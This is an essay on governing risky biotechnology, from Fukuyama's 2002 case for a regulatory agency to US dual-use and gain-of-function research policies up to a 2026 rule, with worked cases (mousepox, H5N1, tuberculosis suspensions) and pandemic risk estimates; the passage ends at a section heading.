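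The comparison with murder is a good answer to anyone who thinks a law must be perfect to be worth having, but it is less helpful with Joy's problem. A law that deters nine out of ten would-be murderers saves most of the people they would have killed, but if a law deters nine out of ten people who each want to release the same contagious disease, the tenth can still start the epidemic. Such a law would still be worth having, because it might prevent the epidemic if only one or two people ever wanted to start one. But people would have to break it far less often than they break laws against murder or cloning, and Fukuyama's examples do not show that any law can achieve this.

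His best example of controlled research was the protection of human subjects. In the 1960s and early 1970s, Americans learned that doctors had injected chronically ill patients with live cancer cells and that researchers had infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis. Researchers in the Tuskegee study had observed 399 poor black men with syphilis for up to 40 years without telling them their diagnosis, and had left many untreated when medicines became available. As Fukuyama recounted, the scandals led to federal rules in 1974 and to the review boards that now examine experiments on people in advance. The scientists had argued that the medical benefits outweighed the harms, and that they were the best judges of both. The government overruled them, and medical research continued under the new rules.

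This is strong evidence that a democracy can limit what scientists do, even when that slows progress somewhat, but weaker evidence that it can act in time, since the rules came only after the abuse. The rules also took hold because the government was paying for the research and made review boards compulsory for federally funded work. An international code adopted after the trials of Nazi doctors had little effect on practice elsewhere. Many doctors resisted it and preferred the Helsinki Declaration of 1964, which their own world association had written. Fukuyama noted all this, although it is in tension with his view that the time for self-regulation had passed.

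### Between permitting everything and banning too much

In 2002 Fukuyama saw two camps in the argument over biotechnology. Libertarians, many scientists and the biotechnology industry thought society neither should nor could restrain the technology. Their opponents were religious believers, environmentalists and people afraid of a return of eugenics, who between them had proposed banning everything from test-tube fertilisation to engineered crops. He thought both positions were misguided and unrealistic, because a society would neither permit everything nor give up research that promised cures. He complained that hardly anyone was working out what kinds of institution could control the pace and scope of the technology.

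Fukuyama admitted that it was odd for him to want a regulator. He had welcomed the deregulation of the 1980s, and he warned that regulation raises costs, stifles invention and gives officials an interest in their own power. He thought the amount of regulation should depend on how much harm a technology could do. Nuclear materials needed strict control, while computers and the internet needed very little because people had to "look hard for downsides". Biotechnology fell in between. Joy had listed intelligent machines among his three great dangers, so the two men disagreed about the size of the threat from computing as well as the remedy. Fukuyama based his case for keeping computing lightly regulated on the harms visible in 2002, so it would not apply to any kind of computing that later proved dangerous.

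He also explained why scientists could not keep regulating themselves. Fukuyama thought self-regulation works best when an industry does little harm to others, the questions are technical, and the firms have their own reasons to behave well. Banks can settle payments under their own rules because they all lose if the system fails. Biologists had regulated gene splicing admirably in the 1970s, but by 2000 American biotechnology firms were spending nearly $11 billion a year on research and employed more than 150,000 people. He thought too much money was now involved, and that most of the companies had no incentive to observe fine ethical distinctions. This is a better answer to Dyson, who wanted scientists to choose their own limits, than any in Joy's essay, because an agreement among professors may not bind companies.

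Fukuyama thought that only a democratic community, acting mainly through its elected representatives, had the authority to decide which ends were good. During the 2001 debate on cloning, Congressman Ted Strickland of Ohio said that the House should follow the best science and keep out theology, philosophy and politics. Fukuyama answered that science cannot determine what ends it should serve, since the same science can produce a vaccine or an infectious agent. Some of the Nazi doctors who tortured prisoners had been real scientists gathering real data. He knew that legislators pander and posture, and that they had once passed eugenic laws based on bad science, but he saw no better way to make such decisions legitimate.

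### The exception for cloned children

Fukuyama still wanted to ban reproductive cloning outright. His moral argument was about the family. A cloned child would be both the child and the twin of one parent and would have no genetic tie to the other. That other parent would watch a younger copy of their spouse grow up. Fukuyama could imagine sympathetic cases, such as a Holocaust survivor with no other way to continue a family line, but did not think they justified a practice that would be harmful on the whole.

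Fukuyama's practical argument was partly about tactics. He thought human cloning would get people used to the idea of designing their children, and he expected it to be possible well before genetic enhancement. No country had a strong constituency in favour of cloning, and many had already banned it. He therefore saw cloning as a "strategic opportunity" to establish that politics could control biotechnology.

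A ban on something few people want is easy to pass, though, so while it could set a useful legal precedent, it is poor evidence that governments can control something people do want. Parents might badly want a treatment that made their children healthier or cleverer, and companies would make money by supplying it. Joy's proposal was harder still, since he was asking people to give up knowledge that might cure them.

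### Healing and enhancing

For most other techniques, Fukuyama wanted to separate good uses from bad ones. For example, doctors can test an embryo's genes before placing it in the womb, either to avoid a fatal disease or because the parents want a boy. He would permit the test and regulate its uses. His general rule was to allow therapy and restrict enhancement, so that doctors could cure cystic fibrosis but not make healthy children taller or more intelligent.

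Critics said that no such line exists. If a doctor may give growth hormone to a child in the shortest 0.5% of the population, it is hard to say why a child in the shortest 5%, or one of average height, should not have it too. The geneticist Lee Silver argued that genetic engineering, whatever its purpose, always adds something that neither parent's genes contained. Fukuyama replied that people with a virus or a broken leg know that something is wrong with them. He also thought a blurred line did not matter much, because regulators draw such lines all the time. For example, they decide how much of a poison to allow in drinking water, though no theory gives the exact figure.

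Fukuyama used a difficult example, Ritalin, to show that a regulator can separate treatment from other uses. Some children cannot function without the drug, while others would only get a pleasant high from it. Many fall in between, meeting some but not all of the criteria for an attention disorder. American law nevertheless allows Ritalin only on prescription and for treatment, which Fukuyama thought was better than banning it or selling it over the counter. But he also complained that it was overused, so the example only partly supports him. A regulator can enforce the distinction against people who plainly have no medical need, but in doubtful cases it has to trust doctors, who may give in to parents and schools.

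Some cases would be difficult even for a regulator with perfect information. A gene that protected healthy children from an infection, for example, would prevent disease, as medicine should, but would also give them an ability that other healthy people lack. Fukuyama wanted an agency to settle such cases by trial and error as it gained experience.

Fukuyama's approach assumes that society can let researchers develop a technique and then decide how people may use it. This assumption is reasonable for embryo testing, where the harm he feared would come from clinics and their customers. With a dangerous virus, the harm may come from the experiment itself or from its published result, and a rule about later uses would then come too late to prevent it.

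### What the agency would do

Fukuyama had little faith in ethics commissions. They had done useful preliminary work, but he thought it was time for "institutions with real enforcement powers". He complained that many professional bioethicists had become skilled at justifying whatever scientists wanted to do. The Human Genome Project, the effort to map all human genes, spent 3% of its budget on studying ethical, legal and social questions. He suggested this could be seen as either a commendable concern for ethics or protection money.

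Fukuyama also did not think the existing American agencies could do the job. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, can reject a procedure only if it is unsafe or does not work, so a safe and effective method of choosing a child's intelligence would pass. The agency had claimed power over human cloning on the theory that a cloned child would be a medical product, but Fukuyama found the legal basis doubtful. He did not ask Congress to widen the FDA's duties because he thought old agencies resist new tasks and then do their old ones less well. He pointed out that when air travel began, the United States did not put the commission that regulated trucks in charge of it.

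Unlike the FDA, the new agency would consider social and ethical effects as well as safety, employ people from outside science and medicine alongside doctors, and have "statutory authority over all research and development", including privately funded work. Until the early 1990s the federal government had paid for almost all American biomedical research and could control it by attaching conditions to the money. By 2002 a laboratory that disliked the conditions could look for a private sponsor. James Thomson had used private money to grow the first human embryonic stem cells at the University of Wisconsin, because the government would not pay for research that harmed embryos.

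Authority over private laboratories is the part of the plan that would be most useful against Joy's dangers, because a pathogen is equally contagious whoever paid for the work. But Fukuyama designed the agency for embryos, drugs and genetic enhancement, which are easier to supervise than weapons work because clinics and drug companies need customers. They have to advertise, keep records and put their names to products. Somebody making a weapon would do none of those things, so an agency would need powers of inspection and a way to find laboratories that had never applied for a licence, neither of which Fukuyama described.

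Fukuyama's proposal also had a problem with the agency's independence. In a footnote, he explained that regulators often end up serving the industry they oversee because they depend on it for money and information. He used this to explain why bioethicists were permissive, but the new agency would depend on the same scientists for its technical knowledge. After his Carnegie Council talk, a questioner asked how regulation could avoid disaster if the dominant groups in society usually set its terms. Fukuyama replied by explaining why even loving parents needed some regulation, which did not answer the question. Hiring outsiders might help if they knew enough to challenge the experts.

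### National rules first

A regulator in one country cannot stop research in another. Fukuyama wrote that strict German laws on genetics, a reaction to Nazi eugenics, had already led most German drug and biotechnology companies to move their laboratories abroad. He thought Asian countries such as Singapore and South Korea were the most likely to stay out of any international agreement, because they had the laboratories to compete and faced less moral opposition from the public.

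Fukuyama accepted that regulation would eventually have to be global, but thought it must begin at home, because governments cannot harmonise their rules until they have some. He also expected other countries to pay close attention to what the United States did, as they had with food and medicines. He did not want a large new world body, and he thought formal international regulation imposed from above had a poor record. Countries could instead negotiate to bring their own rules closer together.

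Fukuyama's model was the approval of medicines. European governments had been aligning their procedures since 1965 and opened a joint agency in London in 1995. A wider scheme that included the United States was voluntary, and drug companies strongly supported it because it could save them from filing the same application in many countries. This precedent is less encouraging than Fukuyama made it sound, because ethical limits don't save companies this work, and a firm that wants to sell a forbidden treatment gains from every country that refuses to join.

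Fukuyama explained more convincingly why trade law could not fill the gap. The World Trade Organization lets countries set food standards stricter than the international ones only if the standards have a scientific basis. A ban on importing cloned embryos would rest mostly on ethics, and another country might challenge it as an unfair barrier to trade. Governments would need somewhere else to settle such disputes.

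### Liberty and moral judgement

Salon (2002) reported that Fukuyama's argument for regulation had already enraged libertarians by May 2002. One reply, Reason's *Clones, Gays, and the Elderly*, argued that he had overestimated the threat from technology and underestimated the threat from regulation. It said the government should let parents choose a child's sex if this caused no serious trouble in America, and should not regulate other techniques until real problems appeared. It also argued that outlawing enhancements that injured nobody else would be tyranny.

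Both sides used South Korea as evidence. In the early 1990s, 122 boys were born there for every 100 girls, because parents were using tests to avoid having daughters. Fukuyama said the Koreans then saw the problem, enforced their existing laws and brought the ratio much closer to normal. He took this as proof that regulation works, while the reply in Reason cited it as proof that a country can wait for a problem to appear before acting. Each had a point, since Korea did correct the imbalance after it appeared, but could do so because it already had laws to enforce.

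Waiting is also riskier for some techniques than for others. Fukuyama gave the example of parents who buy a genetic change to make their child more intelligent. It might have a side effect that appears only when the child is sixty and the parents are dead. By then many other people might have the same change and might have passed it on. The argument for waiting is strongest when harm appears quickly and a new law can stop it, and much weaker for inherited changes and the epidemics Joy feared.

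Libertarians also objected that the state would be enforcing a moral view. A drug maker can dispute the evidence when the FDA rejects its drug, but no experiment can overturn an official's decision to reject a safe treatment because it offends human dignity. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, thought that women should make most of these decisions, since they bear the children. Fukuyama answered that the state already interferes with parents who neglect their children, keep them from school or give them drugs. He also thought that one might presume a future child's consent to being free of a birth defect, but doubted that anyone could presume its consent to being a clone or carrying a non-human gene.

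This reply works best where the child might suffer, and does less to justify forbidding a safe enhancement the child would probably welcome. To justify that, Fukuyama needs his larger claim that enhancement would undermine equality, and people who reject the claim will still think the agency is imposing somebody else's morals. He expected the interested groups to fight over the rules until they reached a compromise. Most regulation does come about this way, but a compromise between organised groups may do little to accommodate an unpopular minority.

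In his book, Fukuyama had cited William Haseltine, who ran the biotechnology company Human Genome Sciences, for making far-reaching claims about what biology would achieve. In *Less Than Human*, Haseltine made fun of the international side of Fukuyama's plan by imagining an "International Agency for Prevention of Personality Altering Medication" that would control brain research. Haseltine was exaggerating, since Fukuyama had said that international rules need not mean a new international organisation. The joke is fairer as a warning about scope, because an agency that may regulate anything affecting human nature could claim power over a large part of medicine.

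### The cloning deadlock

Fukuyama was a member of the President's Council on Bioethics while Congress was debating cloning. The House of Representatives had voted to ban cloning both to produce children and to create embryos for research. Almost everyone wanted to ban cloning to produce children, but the Senate was divided over cloning embryos for research. In May 2002 Fukuyama told the Carnegie Council that neither of the competing Senate bills had the votes to proceed. He hoped the deadlock might lead to a compromise that created a regulator like Britain's.

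That year the Council issued its report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*, which proposed a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research. Fukuyama wrote no personal statement for it. He set out his views later in *Human biomedicine and the problem of governance* (Fukuyama, 2005), which rejected the charge that the Council had been unbalanced on the moral status of embryos. Such a moratorium would have suited his approach if somebody had used the four years to build a regulator. He had told the Council's chairman, Leon Kass, that its work would have no lasting effect unless it left an institution behind.

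Congress enacted neither the moratorium nor the wider ban. Fukuyama and a colleague, Franco Furger, later drew up a fuller plan for an American agency modelled on Britain's embryology authority, which Congress did not create either. Fukuyama had foreseen much of the difficulty in his book. The biotechnology industry opposed regulation, most scientists wanted their profession to regulate itself, and patient groups wanted cures. The subject also cut across party lines, so many legislators preferred to avoid it. He thought that avoiding it was itself a decision, because the technology would keep developing without them.

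Fukuyama had tried to persuade the biotechnology industry that rules were in its interest. In the early 1990s Monsanto, a leading maker of engineered crops, considered asking the government for stricter regulation, including labels on its products. New managers dropped the idea because there was no scientific evidence of a risk to health. European consumers then turned against the crops, the European Union required labels in 1997, and American farmers who could not separate engineered crops from others lost important export markets. Monsanto's executives later recognized their mistake. Fukuyama warned biotechnology companies that they could help to write acceptable rules in advance or face a public outcry after an accident. Otherwise, he thought, rules on human cloning might have to wait until a failed attempt produced a horribly deformed child.

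## Drawing a legal line around dual-use research

Fukuyama wanted to let scientists develop a technique and then regulate how clinics used it. A government that fears an escaped germ has to act before anyone does the experiment, so it needs to describe which experiments are too dangerous. Since 2004 Americans have tried to do this both by listing dangerous germs and risky kinds of experiment, and by naming the outcomes that researchers must not produce, whatever germ they work with. The policy that the United States Government issued on July 20, 2026 relies on outcomes.

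### One experiment, two uses

Scientists who design a vaccine need to know how a germ might escape it to tell how long the vaccine will work. The same finding would help someone who wanted to defeat the vaccine. The practical skills overlap too, because a person who can grow a virus to make a vaccine can also grow it to make a weapon. The two uses differ in intent, and a grant reviewer learns only what the applicant chooses to say about that.

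A rule could cover dangerous experiments whatever the scientists intend, but the danger may be unknown until the experiment is over. The standard example comes from Australia, where plagues of mice damage crops. In 2001 scientists there reported trying to make mice infertile with an altered mousepox virus. The virus killed mice instead, including many that the scientists had vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and readers of the paper feared that someone might make smallpox deadlier in the same way. A rule against defeating vaccines would not have stopped the team, because they did not plan to defeat one.

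Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks this problem is part of research itself. She said scientists do experiments because they cannot always predict what the experiments will produce. Her remark appears in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in the journal Science.

### The Fink report

A US National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink considered the mousepox result among other cases. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out or published the results. They included experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a germ resistant to useful drugs, or help it spread.

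The committee did not want to ban these experiments. It thought scientists should do most of the reviewing themselves, through the biosafety committees that universities already had, and that a national board should advise on difficult cases. The government set up such a board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, but gave it no power to stop an experiment or a publication.

### The bird flu papers

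In 2011 the board received two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that seldom infected people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each produced a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. They wanted to know whether bird flu could evolve to spread among people. If it could, health officials might learn from the experiments which changes to watch for in wild viruses.

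The scientists had already finished the work, so the board could influence only who read about it. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, and more than a dozen colleagues first recommended publishing the papers without some of the details, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). Kurzweil and Joy had suggested much the same for the 1918 influenza genome.

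The compromise failed because nobody had built a system for sharing the missing details. Officials would have had to decide which laboratories around the world needed the details, send them without breaking export and freedom-of-information laws, and trust every recipient to keep them secret. When the board met again in March 2012, it had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not at all. Members voted unanimously for a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

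Both sides had a serious argument. A laboratory that monitors wild viruses can look for a warning sign only if someone has described it, but no one can withdraw a description once it is public. The dispute also showed that publication is a poor place to draw the line, because by then the virus existed in two laboratories and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. The papers prompted a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, and in 2014 the government paused funding for a wider group of experiments, as The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* recounted.

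### Lists of agents, 2012 to 2024

While the board was still considering the papers, the government issued its first policy on dual-use research. It covered only projects that used one of 15 listed agents and might produce one of seven effects, most of them close to the Fink committee's categories. In 2014 a companion policy required universities to identify and review such work themselves.

In 2017, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, and other agencies also became responsible for flagging grant applications for experiments that might produce a new pandemic. They could then refuse funding or require extra safety measures. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) explained in The New York Times that this framework was a response to the bird flu experiments. Critics complained that the government did most of these reviews in secret.

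A list of agents is easy to apply because a microbiologist can quickly check whether her bacterium is on it. But agents are usually added only after they have caused alarm. The 2012 list included bird flu and the 1918 flu virus, which no laboratory had until scientists reconstructed it. It left out mousepox and the coronavirus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. Carrie Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH policy official, told a Senate committee that American oversight had been evolving as new threats emerged. That is a reasonable way to improve a list, but it means the rules don't cover the first dangerous experiment with each new agent.

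In 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy replaced all three policies with a single one. It had one category for listed agents and another for pathogens that researchers might make more capable of causing a pandemic. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more experiments would need special review than before, but fewer than under an earlier proposal. The Dispatch noted that the pandemic category included work on extinct viruses such as the 1918 flu strain, but that work on countermeasures, such as testing antiviral drugs, did not need the review.

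The new policy pleased people who usually disagreed. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter control, gave it an A minus, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported. He found it much clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the research under review. Gronvall, who worried more about hindering useful work, thought the policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it. Officials had little chance to do so, because on May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it.

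### A line drawn by outcomes

The policy that finally replaced it applies to any microorganism, toxin or infectious material that can harm people, animals, plants, food, water or the environment, rather than only to agents on a list. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and is also capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system or a loss of trade in an important farm product.

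The seven outcomes have a long history, as a comparison with the Fink report shows.

| Fink report, 2004 | US policy, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Making a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine |
| Resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs | Resistance to useful preventive measures or treatments, or escape from detection |
| Escape from diagnosis or detection | Included in the outcome above |
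| Making a germ more virulent, or a harmless one virulent | Making an agent's effects more harmful |
| Making a germ spread more easily | Making an agent more stable, or easier to transmit or disseminate |
| Changing the range of hosts it infects | Changing the range of hosts or tissues it infects |
| Turning an agent or toxin into a weapon | No separate outcome |
| No such category | Making people, animals or plants more susceptible |
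| No such category | Re-creating an extinct or eradicated agent |

The two outcomes missing from the Fink report were already in the 2012 policy. A footnote also extends the ban to mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life.

Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, dismissed complaints about the policy's breadth as "nonsense" because the Fink committee had drawn up similar categories 22 years earlier. He is right about where the categories came from, but the committee used them to choose experiments for review, and the government now uses them to decide which experiments it will refuse to fund. A loose definition can do much more harm when it leads to a ban than when it only leads to a review.

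### One grant application

A microbiologist at an American university might want a federal grant to study how a bacterium that infects cattle becomes resistant to a common antibiotic. Before applying, she must decide whether her project is dangerous gain-of-function research, might turn out to be, or is neither, and attest to her answer in writing. An official appointed by the university for this purpose then certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is truthful.

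If she thinks the project might qualify, she takes it to the university's review committee. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest, and the policy encourages universities to include local residents. She and the committee write a first analysis of the risks and benefits before she applies. If the agency then considers paying for the project, she and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must include changes to the experiment that keep it from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research, and it may also cover things like computer security and who can enter the laboratory.

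The agency sends these papers to a new, independent, government-wide review body. Its members are to include biologists, doctors, ethicists, and experts in law enforcement and national security. It should make a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", so difficult cases could take longer. Officials can ask for a decision within 30 days if the work is critical to national security or necessary in a declared health or farming emergency, and if its potential benefits exceed its risks.

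Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, was only partly right when he wrote in The Wall Street Journal that funders would no longer be able to grade their own homework. The agencies will have to get a recommendation from an outside body whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. But the agencies jointly set up that body, and the agency funding the grant still makes the final decision.

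If the microbiologist gets her grant, the university committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan. Suppose in the second year the bacteria begin to spread between animals much more easily. If the work may now meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, she has to stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognize and report the change, she could lose the grant and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The university, which may depend on hundreds of other grants, could face the same penalty.

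The terms of her award are also supposed to state that compliance with the policy is material to the government's decision to pay. This makes it easier to use the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages for defrauding the government and gives a share to private people who bring a successful case. A colleague who exposed a false attestation might therefore be paid for doing so, whereas Joy expected scientists to suffer for making this kind of report.

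Now suppose that she attests, wrongly, that her project raises no concern. The agency reviews all such statements for projects it is considering and may notice the mistake. The independent body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of the negative statements each year, but the policy sets no minimum. Even at the maximum, a false statement has a three-in-four chance of not being audited. The heavy penalties may still deter a researcher who knows that her statement is false, but they do little to correct one who has failed to see the danger.

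### How much risk is substantial?

Whether the government funds the application depends mainly on two phrases in the policy. The government will not fund research with a "substantial risk" of producing one of the seven outcomes, but it may, after review, fund research that "could potentially result" in one. The policy does not define "substantial risk". For research to meet the "could potentially result" standard, specialists must expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely.

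This gives reviewers some idea of how much risk calls for review, but not how much calls for a ban. Suppose specialists thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the cattle bacteria would become more transmissible. On a fair reading of the policy, one reviewer could call this a substantial risk and reject the project, while another could call it a potential risk and approve the project with changes.

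Other parts of the text make the distinction harder to apply. One table permits potentially dangerous research after review, but the definition of a risk plan rules out using the plan to allow such research. On a strict reading, the microbiologist would have to change her experiment until it was no longer even potentially dangerous, which would make potentially dangerous research almost as restricted as the banned category. According to a footnote, readers should weigh a project's possible contribution to medicine against its possible harm, but the footnote does not explain whether a large enough benefit can exempt a project that otherwise meets the definition of dangerous research.

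The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) identified the same problem, calling the difference between dangerous and potentially dangerous research "ambiguous as written". The text supports this criticism.

The line is much clearer for purely computational research, which the policy does not prohibit, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The rules apply once somebody seeks federal money to make the agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reported that the government will only monitor the combination of biology and artificial intelligence, through an interagency group.

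The practical case for this exemption is that much ordinary biology now happens on computers, and that the 2025 trial of beginners suggested information alone does not enable most of them to do the laboratory work. But a dangerous design, like the 1918 genome, can reach someone who has the skill to use it and doesn't need a federal grant. The exemption also conflicts with another part of the policy, which includes an "information hazard" among the serious consequences that can make laboratory research dangerous.

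### Testing the two methods

The mousepox experiment shows the limits of both methods. The 2012 policy would not have covered it, because mousepox was not among the 15 agents. The 2026 policy covers every agent, but the Australian team could have attested in good faith that they expected to produce infertile mice. If American funders had paid for the work, the duty to stop and report within 24 hours would have applied only after the mice had died. Stopping then could have prevented further experiments, but the team would already have known how to make the virus deadlier. The policy only suggests that journals consider extra review for such papers.

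Outcome rules work much better for the 1918 influenza virus, because the scientists who reconstructed it intended to do so. A ban on re-creating extinct agents would have covered their project from the start, without requiring anyone to predict a result. An agent list could have included the virus only if the people drafting the list had thought to include something extinct. This does not settle whether the ban is wise. The advisory board supported publication of the work in 2005, and the 2024 policy would have allowed a similar project after review. The 2026 policy appears to offer federally funded scientists no such route.

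The H5N1 experiments are also fairly easy to classify by outcome. Both teams were testing whether the virus could spread between mammals, and Wain-Hobson cited their work as an example of what the new policy prohibits. If the American government had applied such a rule before funding the experiments, the advisory board might never have had to choose between publishing and suppressing the results. But health officials would also have missed whatever the papers taught them about wild viruses.

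Tuberculosis is a harder test for rules based on outcomes. The bacterium was not on the 2012 list, and experts usually don't expect it to cause a pandemic, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. But scientists study how it becomes resistant to those antibiotics, and resistance is one of the seven outcomes. After the 2025 executive order, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that NIH would terminate or suspend projects that met the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH suspended about 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis.

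Treatment Action Group (2025), a research and activist organization that works on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them. NIH had flagged 12 of those under the category for resistance to treatment. According to the group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium resists drugs or evades the immune system, and some involved attempts to weaken it. Huxiu reported that NIH had also stopped some projects that used no pathogen and studied only the antibodies people produce against one.

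The list caused a dispute within NIH. Staff at its infectious disease institute had identified projects that might meet the definition, then removed some that they judged safe. Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group, citing The Washington Post, said that he had overruled experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a post in which NIH replied that the staff had acted "inappropriately" because they had been asked only to identify projects that could potentially meet the definition.

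The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ over whether staff who were asked to identify research that might be dangerous should also have judged whether it actually was. If their job was only to identify it, almost any study of drug resistance belongs on the list until someone reviews it. A short pause for review would be defensible, but many of these projects had been waiting for more than a year when the 2026 policy appeared. ASM had led a protest letter in July 2025, whose signers argued that the research was already highly scrutinized and that suspending it would slow the development of treatments.

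The 2026 policy might let many of the tuberculosis studies resume, since a reviewer could decide that an experiment on a slow, treatable disease would not cause serious harm to society. The old list would not have delayed these studies, but only because it omitted the bacterium, so it would not have delayed a project that made tuberculosis untreatable either.

### Too lax or too strict

Reactions to the new policy depended on more than whether people supported or opposed regulation. Lipsitch had cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked, but he was less sure about the policy that followed. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

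A researcher makes the first judgement about her own work. If she and her university read "substantial risk" narrowly, few projects will reach the independent body, and audits might not catch many of the rest. A cautious university might instead send every doubtful project for review, because one missed case could cost it five years of federal funding. Scientists who could not wait months for approval would then choose safer subjects.

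Gronvall expected the policy to be too restrictive and told Reardon that its purpose was to "put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious disease. Wain-Hobson replied that this made no sense, because NIH itself pays for such research. His reply is a fair answer to her claim about motive, but a policy can discourage research unintentionally, and the tuberculosis suspensions are good evidence that a broad definition can stop useful work.

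ASM made a similar complaint in its statement, without questioning anyone's motives. It supported strong oversight but thought broad definitions and high penalties would stop some research the country needed for future outbreaks. It also objected that the policy might now label past work "dangerous" even if the scientists had fully complied with earlier rules. That objection is weak, since the earlier rules may have been too lenient. ASM's request for clearer definitions is harder to answer, and Lipsitch shared the concern even though he wants tighter control.

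The government argues that some experiments are too risky for anyone to do, whatever scientists might learn from them. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) described the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. He argued that all scientists should weigh the risks and benefits of every experiment, whether or not it is classed as high-risk. The policy also makes oversight somewhat more public than it was before 2024. The independent body must publish its members' names and report on its recommendations every year, although it can leave out sensitive details.

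In his newspaper article, Bhattacharya compared the care he expected of biologists with that of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who calculated in 1942 that his first nuclear chain reaction would not blow up Chicago. The comparison makes the biologists' task sound more exact than it is, because Fermi could work from measurements of how a reactor behaves, while the Australian scientists had no equation to predict what their virus would do. The policy does not require such certainty either, since it allows some experiments with a known potential for harm to go ahead after review.

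### The missing guidance

The agencies could remove much of this uncertainty by explaining how they would apply the definitions, ideally with examples of experiments on each side of the line. The policy sets two deadlines for guidance, although reports generally mentioned only the first. Counting from July 20, funding agencies had 120 days, until November 17, 2026, to issue guidance to universities. The heads of government departments have 180 days, until January 16, 2027, to issue guidance for their own departments.

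Both NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) and FASEB's *Washington Update*, from a federation of biology societies, mentioned only the 120-day deadline. The longer deadline matters for the suspended projects, which must wait for both the departments' guidance and the independent review body. Universities also have 180 days to set up their review committees and cannot send potentially dangerous proposals to an agency until their procedures are in place.

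The review body was due sooner, within 90 days: by October 18 counting from the policy's date, or by October 26, the date Huxiu gave, counting from its public release on July 28. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the flagged projects as paused. On November 17, the law firm Jones Day (2026) summarized the policy in a newsletter without mentioning any guidance. Neither the guidance to universities nor the review body seems to have been announced by December 2026, though agencies may have done some of this work without publicity.

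## When an experiment is reckless

The 2026 policy forbids federal funding for work with a "substantial risk" of certain outcomes, but does not put a number on the risk. To call an experiment reckless, a regulator would need to know how much harm it might do to other people, how likely that harm is, whether the researcher should have known the risk, and whether safer work could have achieved the same thing. Biologists came closest to estimating the risk in numbers when they argued about making bird flu more contagious, but their estimates of the chance of disaster differed by a factor of about 40 million.

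### Three numbers to multiply

Insurers measure a risk by multiplying the probability of an event by its cost. For a laboratory virus, this means multiplying three numbers:

expected deaths per year = chance that a worker catches the virus × chance that it then spreads widely × deaths if it does

Expected deaths are an average over everything that might happen. An experiment with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people has 1,000 expected deaths, although it would almost certainly kill nobody.

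Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, made this calculation for a contagious and deadly influenza virus. In the records they used, from American laboratories that handled the most dangerous agents, workers at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had caught four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Simple models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one such infection would spread around the world. A single laboratory would therefore have a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year.

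Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's people. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill 1% to 60% of those infected, with the upper figure roughly matching the death rate among known H5N1 cases. In a world of 7 billion people, that means 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. They first printed the range as 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not follow from their inputs, and corrected it to 20 million to 1.6 billion in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015). The expected toll was 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths for each year of work in one laboratory.

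They offered these figures as an illustration for others to challenge. The figures might be too high because laboratories doing this work usually have extra safeguards, and because a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. The figures might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which made level 3 look safer than it was.

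### Once in 33 billion years

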